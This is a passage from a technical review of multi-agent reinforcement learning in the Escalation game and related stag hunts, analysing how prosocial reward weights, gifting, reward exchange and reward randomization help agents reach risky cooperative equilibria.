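Zhou and colleagues tested three established methods on the game, each with three random seeds, and none found a cooperative equilibrium. The first was ordinary policy gradient, restarted with different random numbers. The second, diversity-inducing policy gradient (DIPG), rewards a new policy for visiting different states than earlier policies did. The third, random network distillation (RND), gives an agent a bonus for observations that a second network predicts badly, which are usually unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which pushes each new policy away from earlier ones, found the optimal equilibrium on its second attempt, which shows that it can be learned.

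These agents observe L, so a longer streak gives them an unfamiliar observation, and the RND bonus should have encouraged them to extend it. RND still failed, which suggests that the penalty was part of the problem, although a bonus of a different size might have worked.

Liu and Fang used the harsher version with k = 1.5 and a reappearing light, in episodes of 30 steps. Over five seeds, their risk-seeking method clearly outperformed six others, including independent policy gradient and a multi-agent form of PPO whose value estimates use information from both agents. When they removed all of its special components, their method didn't learn an effective policy.

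These are failures to reach cooperation. They don't show whether ordinary learners would hold a long streak if training started from one.

Peysakhovich and Lerer had reported in 2017 that selfish agents' payoffs in their version of the game fell smoothly as the penalty rose, with no sudden collapse. They attribute this to the many possible streak lengths, which let agents respond to a higher penalty by settling on a slightly shorter streak. In their grid stag hunt, by contrast, the main alternatives were always hunting and never hunting. In the calculation for a noisy partner, streak length also falls smoothly as the penalty rises.

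The two results may not conflict at all. Several differences between the experiments could account for the contrast:

- **The penalty.** Peysakhovich and Lerer varied k, while Zhou and colleagues tested only 0.9. A curve that falls smoothly can already be near its lowest point by then.
- **What the papers measured.** Peysakhovich and Lerer averaged payoffs over repeated runs, and Zhou and colleagues counted the equilibria that each method found. An average can fall smoothly even if every single run is all or nothing, because fewer and fewer runs succeed. Peysakhovich and Lerer's own account is ambiguous here. They explain the smooth curve by the intermediate streak lengths, but write in their introduction that each group converges to always playing either the safe or the risky equilibrium.
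- **The available moves.** With four moves instead of five, an untrained partner follows 25% of the time instead of 20%. This raises the penalty below which early updates favour following, but only from about 0.23 to 0.29.
- **The training.** Peysakhovich and Lerer used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, for 500,000 episodes, with a convolutional network that processed an image of the board. Zhou and colleagues used PPO with a small network that received seven numbers.

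The first two differences seem the most likely explanations, because either would be enough on its own, without any disagreement about how agents learn. The change in moves is too small to matter much at k = 0.9, and the effect of the training differences is hard to guess. Training selfish agents at several values of k and reporting the final streak length of every run would do much to settle the question.

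These direct tests of ordinary learners in Escalation date from 2017 to 2023. The newer papers on equilibrium selection discussed above used other games, so they support the explanation but don't replicate those tests.

### Payoffs that no equilibrium includes

Escalation has the same stopping-point equilibria, with the same payoffs, for every positive k, because neither agent ever follows alone in them. Changing k can therefore affect what agents learn only through outcomes that no longer occur once learning has finished.

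Peysakhovich and Lerer give another example, a game they call Harvest, in which young plants appear on a grid and later mature. Picking a young plant earns 1 point for the agent that picks it, while picking a mature one earns 2 points for both agents. Agents can rush for young plants or wait for them to mature. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that changing how long plants stay young doesn't change the payoff of either equilibrium, but it does change what untrained agents experience. If plants are mature for most of their lives, agents moving at random often pick mature ones and can discover the benefit of waiting without having planned to wait.

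Random exploration helps much less when the reward requires two agents to be in the same place at the same time. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so early in training that agent tends to meet it alone and learns to avoid it. In a variant where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they were so unlikely to step on it together while exploring.

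Liu and Fang describe Escalation as hard to explore for the same reason. On a 5×5 grid, two agents moving at random are both on the light about once in 625 steps, which is at most about one 50-step episode in 12. Each agent has five actions, so each further joint step makes a streak 25 times less likely. A streak of three joint steps would occur by chance about once in 8,000 episodes, and a streak of five about once in five million. Agents therefore have to build long streaks up from shorter ones, but at k = 0.9 they learn to leave from their first experiences of following.

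Rarity and risk therefore amplify each other in this game, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Another set of grid experiments comes closer to separating their effects.

### A stag hunt in which trust is cheap

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained agents on eight versions of a 5×5 grid stag hunt. Each agent receives a reward of 25 for catching the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for meeting the stag alone. An agent that receives any of these rewards stops moving, and the episode ends when both agents have received one. The versions differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random positions, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random position, and whether the stag follows the nearest agent or moves at random.

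In a two-by-two game with these payoffs, hunting is the better choice if the other agent hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 0.12. Joint hunting is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but it isn't by the usual definition. From uniformly random starts, the gradient dynamics of the matrix game would reach joint hunting about 97% of the time.

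The grid results were very different. Yasir and colleagues ran independent PPO five times on each version. In five versions, the agents learned a mixture of hunting and foraging. In the other three, they ended up almost always foraging and earned about 4 points between them, compared with 50 for a successful hunt. Tuning the training settings and extending training from 1,000 to 12,000 iterations didn't change this.

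Better policies did exist in those three versions, because agents that first trained without any reward for foraging went on to earn much more in the original game. Yasir and colleagues then paired these more cooperative policies with the foraging ones and measured the average payoffs. Those payoffs imply thresholds between about 0.10 and 0.19, so hunting was still the better choice against a partner equally likely to use either policy.

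Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, which they define by how many of its features are random. The results don't fully fit this explanation. Agents ended up foraging in one version where only the stag's movement was random, but not in another where its starting position was random too. In all three failures, the stag moved randomly rather than toward the agents, who had to reach it at the same moment. Meanwhile, either agent could walk onto a plant, collect 2 points and leave the hunt.

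A single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward also performed poorly in the same three versions. Such a policy faces no risk that a partner will fail to cooperate, which suggests that the main obstacle there was finding the joint action. The same control would be useful in Escalation at k = 0.9. If a single controller learned long streaks easily, risk would explain most of the independent agents' failures. If it failed as well, the more likely cause would be that joint steps are rare.

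## Giving weight to the partner's reward

An agent that leaves its partner alone in Escalation costs that partner kL points but loses nothing itself, so a selfish learner has no reason to take the loss into account. Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy is to train an agent on a mixture of both rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer give agent i the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α is its prosociality. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent at 0.5 fully prosocial. The rules of the game stay the same, so researchers can still measure how many points each agent really earns.

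### How prosociality lowers the threshold

In the stag hunt from the background section, an agent that switches from hare to stag also changes its partner's payoff. A partner who hunts stag gets a instead of c, and a partner who hunts hare gets b instead of d. Once the agent gives these changes a weight of α, and its own payoff a weight of 1 − α, stag becomes more attractive by α(b − c), whatever the partner does. The belief threshold is then

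p* = ((d − c) − α(b − c)) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

Since b is larger than c, the threshold falls as α rises. Joint stag remains an equilibrium at every α because it gives both agents a higher reward than any other outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that the basin of attraction of joint stag grows with either player's α rests mainly on these two facts. They also prove that there is some α, no higher than 1, at which a single prosocial agent is enough to make joint stag the only outcome that attracts learners.

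With the payoffs in the background table, the threshold is (11 − 13α)/12. It falls from 0.92 for a selfish agent to 0.375 for a fully prosocial one, so the prosocial agent does better by hunting stag even if it thinks its partner is slightly more likely to hunt hare than stag.

With exact gradients, the agents end at joint stag if θ₁ + θ₂ starts above the sum of their two thresholds, so we can calculate how much the basin grows. From uniformly random starts, two selfish agents reach joint stag 1.4% of the time, as before. This rises to 25% if one agent is fully prosocial and 72% if both are. The selfish agent in the mixed pair still moves toward stag only when its partner hunts stag more than 11/12 of the time, but a prosocial partner is much more likely to reach that rate.

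If α is raised further, above 11/13 (about 0.85), the prosocial agent hunts stag whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner eventually joins it. But the agent also hunts stag with a partner that never stops hunting hare. It then gets −10 instead of 1, while its partner gets 3 instead of 1, so the pair is worse off by 9 points. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider values up to 0.5, at which an agent gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total reward goes up.

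Even an agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of 0.5 can be exploited if the game isn't a stag hunt. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, such an agent facing a defector values cooperating at 2.5 (the average of 1 for itself and 4 for its partner) and defecting at 2. It therefore cooperates, and its selfish partner has no reason to stop defecting.

### The threshold in Escalation

Escalation has a = 1, b = d = 0 and c = −kL at each step, so for an agent that looks one step ahead the threshold becomes

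p* = (1 − α)kL / (1 + kL).

Peysakhovich and Lerer don't apply their formula to the game in this way. The figures below are calculations for k = 0.9:

| Streak length L | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

At α = 0.5, the threshold stays below one half however long the streak is. A fully prosocial agent gives equal weight to its own loss from being left alone and its partner's. If the partner is equally likely to follow or leave, these two risks cancel, and the point for another joint step makes following the better choice.

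The same holds for whole plans. For a selfish agent at k = 0.9, stopping at M is risk-dominant over stopping earlier, at N, only if M is more than 1.9N. For two fully prosocial agents, stopping later is always risk-dominant.

Prosociality doesn't remove the early-stopping equilibria, though. If one agent always stops after five steps, a partner that takes a sixth step alone loses 4.5 points and helps nobody, so it should also stop at five unless its α is exactly 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer state in a corollary that, in games with many strategies, a high enough α leaves the best equilibrium as the only one that learning can reach. Their proof assumes that some α below 1 is always high enough, but this fails when b equals d, as in Escalation. In this game, prosociality can only make the long streaks easier to reach.

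It may not make them easy enough for untrained agents. Suppose again that both agents follow with the same probability q at every step. If both are fully prosocial, each gains by following more often when

2q(1 + q) > k(1 − q + 2q²).

At k = 0.9, q has to be above 0.30, compared with 0.83 for selfish agents. Untrained agents with five actions follow 20% of the time, so on average their first updates still push them towards leaving. They would learn to follow only if k were below about 0.55, or about 0.71 in the original game with four moves. For selfish agents, the limits on k are 0.23 and 0.29.

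Giving weight to the partner's reward helps an agent only if its partner is learning too. Suppose the partner follows 60% of the time and never changes. At L = 10 a selfish agent would leave, but a fully prosocial one follows, because 0.6 is above its threshold of 0.45. By following instead of leaving, it loses 3 points on average and makes its partner 6 points better off. A learning partner might respond by following more reliably, and the prosocial agent would then get its points back. As Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge, an agent whose partner doesn't adapt enough does better by being selfish.

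### Two agents, five agents and the weakest link

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested prosociality in a matrix game that pays 2 for a shared stag and 1 for foraging. They varied the payoff for hunting alone, set each agent's α to 0 or 0.5, and trained the agents by policy gradient from random starting policies. Selfish agents did badly when hunting alone was costly. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both, though neither change guaranteed success. In the background table's calculation, the second prosocial agent makes a much larger difference (72% against 25%). The benefit of adding it therefore seems to depend on the payoffs and the agents' starting policies.

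They then put five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making the centre prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a complete network, where all agents are connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. This makes sense because an outer agent in the star needs to trust only the centre, while an agent in the complete network has four neighbours, so a single reliable one accounts for only a quarter of its payoff.

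Prosociality failed in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort level eᵢ from 0 to 5, and each receives

A × (the lowest effort in the group) − eᵢ.

If A is above 1, any effort level that all five agents share is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is an effort level of 5. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

If the other four choose at random, an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 raises the group's lowest effort only if all the others have chosen 5, which happens once in 1,296 times. A selfish agent should therefore make the extra effort only if A is above 1,296. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed each agent's own reward with the group's average. If the two have equal weight, the agent counts only 60% of the cost of its effort, and the required A falls to about 778. Prosociality makes the agent care more about the group's result,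 but its extra effort still doesn't improve that result if any other agent chooses less than 5.

Two-player Escalation has a similar structure, since the agent with the shorter plan determines how long the streak lasts. The problem is much milder with only one partner.

### Prosocial agents in the grid games and Pong

For the larger games, Peysakhovich and Lerer compared pairs with zero, one and two prosocial agents. They reported the points earned by one agent, "our agent", which was the prosocial one in the mixed pairs. This choice matters because they want to show that a designer who controls a single agent, and cares only about its score, can still have a reason to make it prosocial.

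Prosociality led to longer coordination and higher payoffs in both Escalation and Escalation Pong. Its effect was gradual, like that of the penalty. The Pong agents trained for 380,000 games with A3C, a policy gradient method that runs many copies of a game in parallel. The effect also appeared in Pong, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the grid.

The effect was weaker in the other two games. In the grid stag hunt, a plant is worth 1 point and a shared stag is worth 5 points to each agent. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game, because even a prosocial agent learns to avoid a stag that it keeps meeting alone. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to join the hunt so that its partner would not face the stag alone. In Harvest, a single prosocial agent helped, because an agent that waits for plants to mature makes it easy for its partner to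 learn to wait. But prosociality had little effect when the risk was extremely high.

These experiments test whether agents reach cooperation. The agents started from random policies and kept the same α throughout, so we can't tell from the results whether a long streak of cooperation would survive if the agents later became selfish.

### A later reimplementation

*The Evolution of Trust* (Nesterov-Rappoport, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Drew University, rebuilds the grid games as open-source software. It varies the risk but keeps the agents selfish, so it doesn't test the prosociality result. It provides more evidence of how selfish agents behave when the penalty is small.

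The agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), neural networks that learn to predict the value of each action. In a low-risk version of Escalation with 100-turn episodes, they made almost no progress for about 15,000 episodes. Then they improved quickly, and when training ended at 20,000 episodes, the average reward was about 50 and the best about 90.

Nesterov-Rappoport concludes that the agents had nearly solved the game. That fits the best episodes, but an average of 50 is only about half of what an unbroken streak would earn. Nesterov-Rappoport also suggests that the agents play "a game of chicken" at the end to decide who takes the penalty. This is unlikely because an agent gains nothing by leaving first.

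This appears to be a single run, and according to the thesis, outcomes depend heavily on the starting conditions. Still, it shows that selfish agents can reach long streaks at low risk. It also shows that short experiments can mislead, since this one would have looked like a failure if it had stopped at 15,000 episodes. Training ended only about 5,000 episodes after the improvement began, so the run provides little evidence about whether the agents would have kept their streaks going.

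### When sharing the reward is not enough

Tang and colleagues object that sharing rewards is "insufficient for solving complex temporal games". Their evidence comes from Monster-Hunt, another grid game, where two agents earn 5 points each for catching a monster together, an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. Agents trained on a shared reward earned significantly lower payoffs than agents trained with Tang and colleagues' method, which also changes the weights on the game's events.

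Risk doesn't seem to explain this failure. If we treat one encounter as a two-by-two game, a selfish agent does better by hunting the monster when the probability that its partner also hunts is above 4/7. For a fully prosocial agent, the threshold is 2/7, which is below 1/2, so sharing the reward makes joint hunting risk-dominant. But the agents can learn that joint hunting is worthwhile only after they arrive at the monster at the same moment, and sharing the reward doesn't make that happen more often.

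Giving weight to the partner's reward can also slow learning. A prosocial agent's reward goes up whenever its partner eats an apple, even if the agent had nothing to do with it. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that when an agent has little influence on what others earn, prosociality mostly adds noise to its reward. This should be less of a problem in Escalation, because nearly every point depends on what both agents do.

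Tang and colleagues' results in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that eat smaller cells, support sharing more than their objection suggests. In the standard version, a fully shared reward reliably led to cooperation, and further training on the original reward raised the average payoff from 3.8 to 4.3. In a more aggressive version, sharing produced some agents that sacrificed themselves to their partner, and other reward weights worked better. The paper's main text doesn't report a shared-reward comparison for Escalation.

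### How much sharing a game needs

Researchers have proposed ways to measure how much agents have to care about each other before they cooperate. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, look for the smallest weight on the partner's reward that makes joint cooperation an equilibrium. They use the logarithms of the payoffs, which favours more equal outcomes, and keep a weight of 1 on the agent's own. With T for the payoff of a lone defector, R for joint cooperation and S for a lone cooperator, the required weight is

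(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

if T is larger than R, and zero otherwise. For Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma it comes to about 0.26. For every stag hunt it is zero, because joint cooperation is already an equilibrium. By this measure Escalation needs no altruism at all, although selfish agents often fail at it. The measure tells us whether cooperation is stable once both agents expect it, and leaves out whether learning will get them there.

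*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a stricter measure, the self-interest level, as the largest share of their own reward that players can keep while cooperation is still the better choice for everyone. Each player gives the rest to the others in equal parts. With two players, keeping a share s is the same as having a prosociality of 1 − s.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended this measure to games too complex to solve on paper. They first trained selfish agents with PPO, then gradually increased the share that the agents gave away, and looked for the share at which the group did about as well as it ever would. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the agents have to escape a bad outcome they have already learned.

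In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents take them all. The group's average reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the threshold for the share kept was between 25% and 29%. One agent in that game only cleaned the river, and all its reward came from its share of the other agents' rewards.

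These levels of sharing are high but still short of an equal split, in which each of the seven agents would keep 14% of its own reward. When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had never met others before, the groups did best at the level of sharing measured as necessary, and slightly worse with an equal split. They suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions produced that reward. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the group's reward. Selfish agents in that game already gained from cooperating in the long run, and the difficulty was discovering this.

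The self-interest level doesn't fit Escalation either, because it assumes that the group always gains when one more agent cooperates. In Escalation, an agent that follows alone lowers the group's total by kL. No amount of sharing up to an equal split can make following the better choice against a partner that is certain to leave.

A more useful measure for Escalation would be the smallest α that makes following worthwhile when the partner might not follow. If the partner follows half the time and k = 0.9, an agent that looks one step ahead needs an α of 0 at L = 1, about 0.44 at L = 10 and about 0.49 at L = 49. With an untrained partner that follows 20% of the time, it needs about 0.58 at L = 1. These values are calculated from the threshold formula, and no published experiment has measured the smallest α that works in the game.

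Researchers can also change the form of the preference. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) draws on findings about how people behave in social dilemmas to combine a weight on others' rewards with a preference for fairness. In Escalation, the two agents' rewards differ only when one is left alone, so a preference for equal rewards would penalize only that outcome.

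### Gifts between selfish agents

Someone can set α only if they control at least one agent's training objective. Gifting leaves the objective unchanged and lets agents choose whether to transfer reward to each other. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each agent can add a gift to its usual action. An agent that gives loses a fixed amount, 10 points in most of the experiments, which is split equally among the other agents.

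Giving always leaves the giver worse off than taking the same action without a gift, so no equilibrium of a one-shot game includes gifts. Wang and colleagues prove that the option to give gifts doesn't change the original equilibria. Gifts can matter only during training, before the agents learn to stop giving them.

They tested this in a stag hunt that pays 2 for a shared stag and 1 for foraging. Each figure is the percentage of 1,024 runs in which DQN agents reached the better equilibrium:

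| Game | Threshold p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone pays −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6, three connected players | – | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6, four connected players | – | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6, repeated for ten rounds | – | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when the risk was highest, but about four out of five runs still failed. At low risk they slightly worsened results, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Wang and colleagues also found that the gift had to grow in proportion to the risk. This could be a problem in Escalation, where the penalty changes at every step, so no single gift size would suit the whole streak.

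Wang and colleagues describe gifts as reducing the risk of hunting, but this doesn't fully explain why gifts work. In a one-shot game, an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change which action gives the higher reward. Any benefit has to come from the way the agents learn.

One possible explanation applies to the policy gradient agents in their mathematical analysis. Learning strengthens an action in proportion to how likely it already is and how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average. Giving lowers that average, so both actions without a gift look better by comparison, and whichever of them is already more likely gets the bigger boost. An agent that starts out inclined to hunt can therefore become more so. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the DQN agents in the table, which learn differently.

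### Exchanging reward differences

Fixed gifts also stop suiting the game if its rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that adjusts the payments automatically. After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.

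In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector that repeatedly exploits its partner reports T, and the partner, whose average is S, replies with S − T. The defector ends up with S and the partner with T, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and they transfer no reward.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in a version of Harvest with 12 agents, and in Coin, where an agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2 points. They ran each method 20 times, first with fixed rewards and then with rewards that changed during training in four ways: a steady rise to about five times the original size, a decay to about 2% of it, an increase in steps, and an irregular wave that shrank over time.

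DRIVE's level of cooperation hardly changed under the first three. Under the wave, it dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. Another method, MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE with fixed rewards, but when the rewards changed, it lost much of its cooperation in nearly every test and sometimes did worse than agents with no payments. LIO, which learns how much to pay, maintained its level of cooperation in the four-player Coin game but not in the others.

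These results are some evidence that agents can keep cooperating when rewards change, but only in social dilemmas, while the payments continue, and when the change affects all agents equally and preserves the order of the payoffs. The method also depends on agents being honest. Altmann and colleagues point out that an agent could send false differences and penalise partners that had done nothing wrong.

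No one has tried DRIVE in Escalation, and it probably wouldn't swap the agents' payoffs there, because the reply uses the neighbour's *average* reward. With a swap, the deserter would lose kL and the agent left behind would lose nothing, so following would never be the worse choice. Suppose instead that one agent leaves after ten joint steps at k = 0.9. Its partner has earned 10 points and lost 9, so the partner's average is still slightly above zero. The deserter's reward for that step is 0, and if it reports this, the reply gives it a small bonus. If the deserter had expected to earn more, it sends no report and gets no reply. DRIVE punishes repeated exploitation, but the danger in Escalation is a single desertion after a long run of cooperation.

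In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) calculate payments from each player's bargaining position. The players take the joint action with the highest total payoff, then pay each other so that each receives a value reflecting what it contributes and what it could threaten to do. Once both agents are on the light in Escalation, their bargaining positions are identical, so each is entitled to half of the best possible total. Following the light together already gives them that, so neither owes a payment. These payments settle how to divide the gains from cooperation, which is rarely in dispute in Escalation because both agents earn the same from every joint step.

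## Changing the weights of the game's own rewards

Prosociality and side payments change whose reward an agent works for. Tang and colleagues instead change the reward for each event in the game, and only during training. Their method, reward randomization, trains pairs of agents on many altered versions of a game and then checks which pair does best in the original. A strategy that is hard to learn in one game may be easy to learn in another with the same moves but different payoffs.

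### Rewards as events times weights

Most games designed by people pay for only a few kinds of event. An agent's reward at each step can then be written as

R = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …,

where each feature φ records whether an event has just happened to the agent, or how large it was, and the matching reward weight w gives its value. Reward randomization keeps the features and draws the weights at random, each between −C and C for some maximum C.

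Escalation needs two features. The first, the joint-step feature, is 1 if both agents have just stepped onto the lit square and 0 otherwise. The second is the streak length L. Tang and colleagues describe it as the number of consecutive joint steps, but it must apply only when the agent has stepped onto the lit square alone, or the weights [1, −0.9] would not give the original game.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best, so [1, −0.9] and [5, −4.5] describe the same problem. The choice of C therefore makes no difference in theory, but very large rewards can make training unstable in practice. Tang and colleagues set C to 5 in both of their grid games. The features can also include the partner's reward, which makes prosociality one more weight to vary.

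### From random weights to a trained pair

The full algorithm, reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG), has four steps:

1. Draw N sets of weights.
2. Train a new pair of agents on each set with ordinary policy gradient. The N runs are independent, so they can go on in parallel.
3. Let every pair play the original game, and score it with an evaluation function E.
4. Take the pair with the highest score and, if necessary, fine-tune it by training it further on the original reward.

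Every equilibrium that Tang and colleagues found gave both agents the same reward, so they used agent 1's reward as E. When they compared RPG with other methods, they counted the training episodes of all N runs toward RPG's total.

Fine-tuning has two purposes. It lets the agents adjust if a pair in equilibrium under the altered weights is not in equilibrium under the original ones. The noise in policy gradient may also help them move from a mediocre strategy to a better one nearby.

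But switching the reward can damage a trained pair, because PPO trains two networks for each agent, a policy that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

Suppose two agents have learned to follow in Escalation with the weights [5, 0]. Their critics predict about 5 points for each remaining joint step. In the original game a joint step gives only 1 point, so each step falls 4 points short of the prediction, and the first updates could make the agents follow less often even though following is still the right choice. Tang and colleagues therefore begin fine-tuning with a critic warm-start, in which they freeze the policies and train only the critics on the original reward. They unfreeze the policies once the critics have adapted,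 and report that this makes learning much more stable.

### How many draws it takes

In the two-by-two stag hunt, the weights are the four payoffs [a, b, c, d]. Tang and colleagues consider drawing each payoff uniformly between −1 and 1 and starting each agent at a random probability of hunting stag. They prove that after N draws, the probability that at least one pair of agents has learned to hunt stag together is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For a single draw, this means a probability of at least 40%.

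The exact figure for agents that follow the gradients is 3/8, or 37.5%. To see why, note that stag is the better reply to a stag hunter if a is larger than b, and the better reply to a hare hunter if c is larger than d. Each of these is true half the time, independently of the other, which gives four equally likely types of game:

| Better reply to stag | Better reply to hare | What the agents learn | Chance of joint stag |
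|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | Both hunt stag | 1 |
| Stag | Hare | Both choose the same action | 1/2 |
| Hare | Stag | They choose different actions | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | Both hunt hare | 0 |

In games where the agents learn to match each other, the outcome depends on the payoffs and the starting point. Swapping the names of the two actions turns any such case into an equally likely one with the opposite outcome, so the agents reach joint stag half the time. The average probability of joint stag over the four types is 3/8.

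The bound should therefore be 1 − 0.625ᴺ. Tang and colleagues get 0.6 in their appendix proof because they also count some games in which the agents learn to choose different actions. In those games both agents may start by moving towards stag, but one of them later turns back.

The correction makes little practical difference, because ten draws give at least a 99% chance of success with either number. Ordinary policy gradient succeeds in 1 attempt in 72 on the game in the background table, so it would need 330 attempts to reach 99%. If the payoff for hunting stag alone fell from −10 to −100, it would need about 24,000 attempts.

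Ten draws are enough at any level of risk because the original payoffs aren't used until the scoring step. Two thirds of the successes come from games where stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the agents don't need to trust each other.

This guarantee covers a game with two actions and a single step. In a larger game, the agents also have to discover the cooperative strategy, and new weights don't necessarily make it easier to find.

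### Escalation without the penalty

With the weights [1, 0], an agent that follows in Escalation earns 1 point if its partner also follows and 0 if not, while leaving always earns 0. Following is therefore never worse than leaving, and the belief threshold is zero at every streak length.

Following is also easier to learn at k = 0 than at k = 0.9. In the simple model where both agents follow with the same probability at every step, learning strengthens following at k = 0.9 only if that probability is above 0.83. At k = 0, any probability above zero is enough, so even the first updates make untrained agents more likely to follow.

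Tang and colleagues found that training with the weights [1, 0] produced the strategy with the best possible payoff in the original game, so they didn't fine-tune it. Two agents that always follow never incur the penalty, so they earn the same with or without it, and neither has a reason to change when the penalty is restored.

The experiment helps show whether ordinary learners fail because cooperating is risky or because joint steps are rare. Removing the penalty doesn't make two wandering agents more likely to step onto the light together, yet the agents learned to cooperate fully without it. The penalty, rather than the rarity of joint steps, was therefore probably the main obstacle at k = 0.9. This is somewhat uncertain because Zhou and colleagues, who documented the failures of ordinary learners, used slightly different rules.

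Tang and colleagues also trained pairs of agents with other weights and plotted the number of joint steps per episode. Different weights led to different equilibria. The paper doesn't explain why particular weights lead to particular streak lengths, but a possible reason follows from the rules. If w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the altered game is Escalation with a penalty multiplier of −w₂/w₁. Against a partner that follows 90% of the time, an agent should stop at L = 10 with the original weights and at L = 30 with [1, −0.3]. While both agents still make mistakes during training, a smaller penalty lets them learn to go further before stopping.

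If the two agents learn to stop at the same length, they are also in equilibrium in the original game. Most games don't have this property. If both weights are negative, meeting on the light can only lose the agents points, so they should learn to avoid it.

The plot covers only a selection of weights, so we can't use it to work out how often a random draw succeeds. For a rough estimate, suppose both weights are uniform between −5 and 5. In a quarter of the draws both are positive, and following is the better choice whatever the partner does. In another quarter w₁ is positive and w₂ negative. Untrained agents with five actions then start learning to follow if −w₂/w₁ is below about 0.23, which happens in about 12% of these cases. Altogether, about 28% of draws favour long streaks from the start, so ten draws would include at least one such draw about 96% of the time.

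The [1, 0] result is evidence that agents can reach long streaks, but it is not direct evidence that they would keep them up with the penalty restored, because the pair never trained under that condition. The simple model gives some reason for optimism, since at k = 0.9 agents that follow more than 83% of the time should learn to follow even more often. But an agent trained with [1, 0] has never lost anything by trusting its partner, so it had no reason to learn when to stop. With a less reliable partner, it could keep following and take the full penalty.

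### The ten-round stag hunt

Tang and colleagues also tried other weights in the ten-round stag hunt described earlier. The original weights are [4, 3, −50, 1], in the order a, b, c, d. After training pairs on several sets of weights, they measured the combined reward of both agents in the original game:

| Weights used in training | Combined reward in the original game |
|---|---|
| [4, 3, −50, 1] (the original) | 20.00 |
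| [4, 0, 0, 0] | 74.76 |
| [0, 4, 4, 0] | about −470 |

The weights [4, 0, 0, 0] reward agents only when both hunt stag, so they remove both the risk of hunting stag and the reward for hunting hare. The pair trained with these weights scored 5.24 points below the maximum of 80. A round in which only one agent hunts stag gives the pair −47 instead of the 8 they get when both do, so one such round in every ten or eleven episodes would account for the gap.

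If the agents made these mistakes independently, each was hunting stag about 99.5% of the time. The belief threshold in the original game is 51/52, or about 98.1%, so the pair would already be in the basin of attraction of joint stag. Further training on the original reward should then make them more reliable, even though agents trained on it from scratch learn to hunt hare.

The weights [0, 4, 4, 0] reward both agents for choosing different actions. A pair that learns to do this perfectly scores 80 points together over ten rounds of the altered game. In the original game, each such round gives one agent 3 and the other −50, for a combined −470 over ten rounds. Success in the altered game therefore doesn't show whether a strategy is good, so the scoring step is still necessary.

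### Monster-Hunt

Monster-Hunt gives agents a safe way to earn points, whereas an agent that leaves in Escalation earns nothing. The game takes place on a 5×5 grid with two apples that stay in place and a monster that moves towards the nearest agent. After an agent eats an apple or meets the monster, that apple or monster reappears on a random square and the game continues.

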